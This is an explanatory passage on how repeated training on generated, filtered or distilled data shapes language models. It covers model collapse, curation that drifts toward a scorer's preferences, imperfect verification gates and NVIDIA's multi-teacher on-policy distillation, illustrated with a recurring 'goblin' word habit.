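Repeated training on generated text can damage a model even without selection. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the original distribution, meaning the rare facts, words and styles. In late collapse, its output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

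"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" attributes model collapse to three kinds of error that accumulate over generations. A finite sample can miss rare events, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. The first alone is enough to cause collapse. If a kind of response has a probability of one in 1,000 and the developer draws 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, a student model that reproduces those samples exactly will never write that kind of response, so no later generation can recover it from the data.

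Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a normal distribution. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's estimate, the variance eventually falls to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment that fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had each generation write the training data for the next. The models still learned part of the task, but their performance declined. Their output shifted towards text to which the original model assigned high probability, and it also included some errors that the original model would never have produced. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

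Sampling noise changes a habit's share more slowly than a biased gate does. With no gate and 10,000 samples per round, chance typically moves the 1% share from the earlier example by about 0.1 percentage points in one round and 0.3 points over ten, in either direction. The gate with pass rates of 60% and 40% raises it every round, by a total of 36 points after ten. Filtering can remove the faulty text that accumulates in an unfiltered loop, but a biased filter also makes habits' shares drift consistently in one direction.

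### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where that direction ends. In their model, a curator sees K samples and picks one, with higher-scoring samples more likely to win according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model trains only on the winners. When K is very large, a response x with score r(x) changes in frequency as follows:

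$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}$$

The denominator is the average of eʳ over everything the current model writes, so responses whose eʳ is above this average become more common and those below it become rarer. The habit in the worked example has the same effect as a lead of 0.405 points, since e^0.405 is about 1.5. In a direct comparison, a response with that lead has a 60% chance of being preferred.

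After t rounds of curation, the original frequency of each response has been multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(t·r(x)). This is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to one tenth of the penalty for a single round. This helps explain why many rounds of a method like RAFT resemble reinforcement learning, even though each round is ordinary training on selected samples.

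Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of eʳ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of eʳ. The process therefore stops only when all remaining responses have the same score. In the end, the model writes only the highest-scoring responses that the first generator could produce. Their relative proportions stay the same, so in theory variety that doesn't affect the score survives. With finite samples, ordinary model collapse could still reduce that variety.

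Variety can disappear quickly. For example, a model might have five equally common, acceptable ways of replying to someone who is upset. If a gate passes one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time, the favoured reply makes up 65% of responses after five rounds of filtering and training, and 94% after ten. The average score rises throughout, and a test that rates one response at a time would show an improvement.

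The proof assumes that the scores have an upper limit and never change, that samples are unlimited, and that each student fits its data perfectly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets users' preferences change along with the model. The equilibrium then changes, and the preferences can drift. This is relevant to developers who regularly collect new comparisons from people who have become used to the assistant's style.

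Ferbach's team illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and the team selected 2,500 of them using a classifier's score. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely, the classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, even though the score did not target any particular class.

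Mixing in real images, which made up two thirds of the training data, kept the ten classes roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off. The theorem limits how far the model can move from the reference data only if curated samples make up less than 1/K of each round's data, where K is the number of samples the curator chooses among. With four to choose among, that means less than a quarter. A larger share may still be safe, but alignment data that is 98% synthetic is well outside the range the theorem covers.

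### When an imperfect gate prevents collapse

A gate doesn't need to be perfect to make generated data useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study questions with two possible answers, of which the generator labels a fraction p wrongly. Their gate keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data when (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

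$$p < p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering, p, is below a threshold p\*, and gets every answer wrong if p is above it. Without a gate, the threshold is 50%. A gate that accepts 95% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones raises it to 61%. If the gate accepts the same share of correct labels but only 10% of wrong ones, the threshold rises to 90%.

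The theorem also assumes that the gate judges every example independently. With limited data, the outcome changes more gradually, and more data isn't always better. In one simulation with a weak gate, student models did best with about 10,000 selected examples and worse with more.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that computes the eigenvalues of matrices, a task with exact answers. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered outputs did worse than the original, which was trained on only 200,000 correct examples. Filtering the outputs with a perfect gate nearly doubled the new model's accuracy. The new model outperformed the original once p\* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a gate that keeps every correct answer and roughly half of the wrong ones.

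In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a set of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A student trained on the eighth of these summaries closest to the professional ones did better than one trained on the complete human dataset, but this gate needed the human summaries. A fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, yet using it to select the training data worked about as well as selecting at random. Using the generator to select worked better than using Llama 3, apparently because the generator favoured examples that were easy to learn. A stronger model is therefore not always a better gate, and developers have to measure φ and ψ on the generator they intend to use.

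These results mostly concern a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients. The verifier uses its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be slightly off, and accepts any data point close enough to that estimate's prediction.

Filtering helps at first because it removes some of the random error in the model's estimate. It also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's. In the long run, the model's estimate converges to the value that the verifier's judgements are centred on, and the early gains level off or reverse unless that value is exactly right. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

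Small generative models showed the same pattern. An image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of verified retraining until its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on the full set of 60,000. Without verification, the output collapsed. The verifier supplied information that the 500 images lacked. It could add only the information it had, so a developer gains most from the early rounds and should test each new model against something other than the verifier.

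Yi and colleagues object that Feng's theory treats generated data as correct data with some labels flipped, whereas a real generator's errors depend on the question. Their own theory has a different limitation, because it assumes there are true coefficients to measure bias against. Unlike a maths problem, the question of how often an assistant should use metaphors has no right answer. For a habit like the goblins, φ and ψ are undefined until the developer decides which uses count as mistakes.

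### Teachers instead of filters

A developer can also pass on behaviour without choosing samples at all. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teachers and combined their abilities through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. As with Nemotron 3.5 Super, the student writes the responses and the teachers supply token probabilities. The training signal for a token is

$$A = \log \pi_T(y) - \log \pi_S(y)$$

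where π_T(y) and π_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the token y after the same preceding text. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. A correct step in a weak answer can therefore gain while the steps around it lose, whereas a gate would have kept or dropped the whole answer.

NVIDIA adopted the method because reinforcement learning on a mixture of many subjects gave each subject only a few samples per batch. It ran the process twice. After the first run, it trained additional teachers from the improved student, then distilled them into the student together with teachers from the first run. For subjects without a specialist, an earlier version of the student was the teacher.

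With a fixed teacher, training doesn't push a habit above the teacher's own probability, whereas repeated passes through a fixed gate can take it close to 100%. Suppose the student writes "goblin" at a certain point with a probability of 1%, while the teacher's probability is 1.5%. The signal is log 1.5, or 0.405, the same advantage the habit had in the worked example. The signal shrinks as the student's probability rises, and reaches zero at 1.5%.

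A behaviour can start becoming more frequent again when the teachers change. If a reward favoured mentions of goblins and NVIDIA trained each new teacher from the latest student, the teacher would mention goblins more often in every cycle, and so would the student. Two cycles leave little room for this growth, but the method doesn't limit the number of cycles. Using an earlier version of the student as a teacher has the opposite effect, because it moves the student back towards its earlier behaviour, both good and bad.

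The teacher also scores only what the student writes, so a phrase the student never uses never receives a score. Under SFT, a single example would be enough to introduce it. Scoring only the student's own output partly protects against picking up a teacher's odd phrases, but not against hidden traits, which can pass through the probabilities of unrelated words.

Distillation leaves the gates in the rest of the pipeline in place. NVIDIA still filtered the SFT data that prepared the student, and some teachers were trained on selected sessions from other companies' models. Anything those gates let through can reach the student through a teacher, and the last step leaves no list of accepted samples for a developer to search.

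OpenAI could find mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data by searching for the word. In a distillation run, where teachers score the student's own text, the same search would show only how often the student already used the word. A developer would have to look at the teachers' scores, which show whether the teacher was making "goblin" more or less likely each time the student wrote it.
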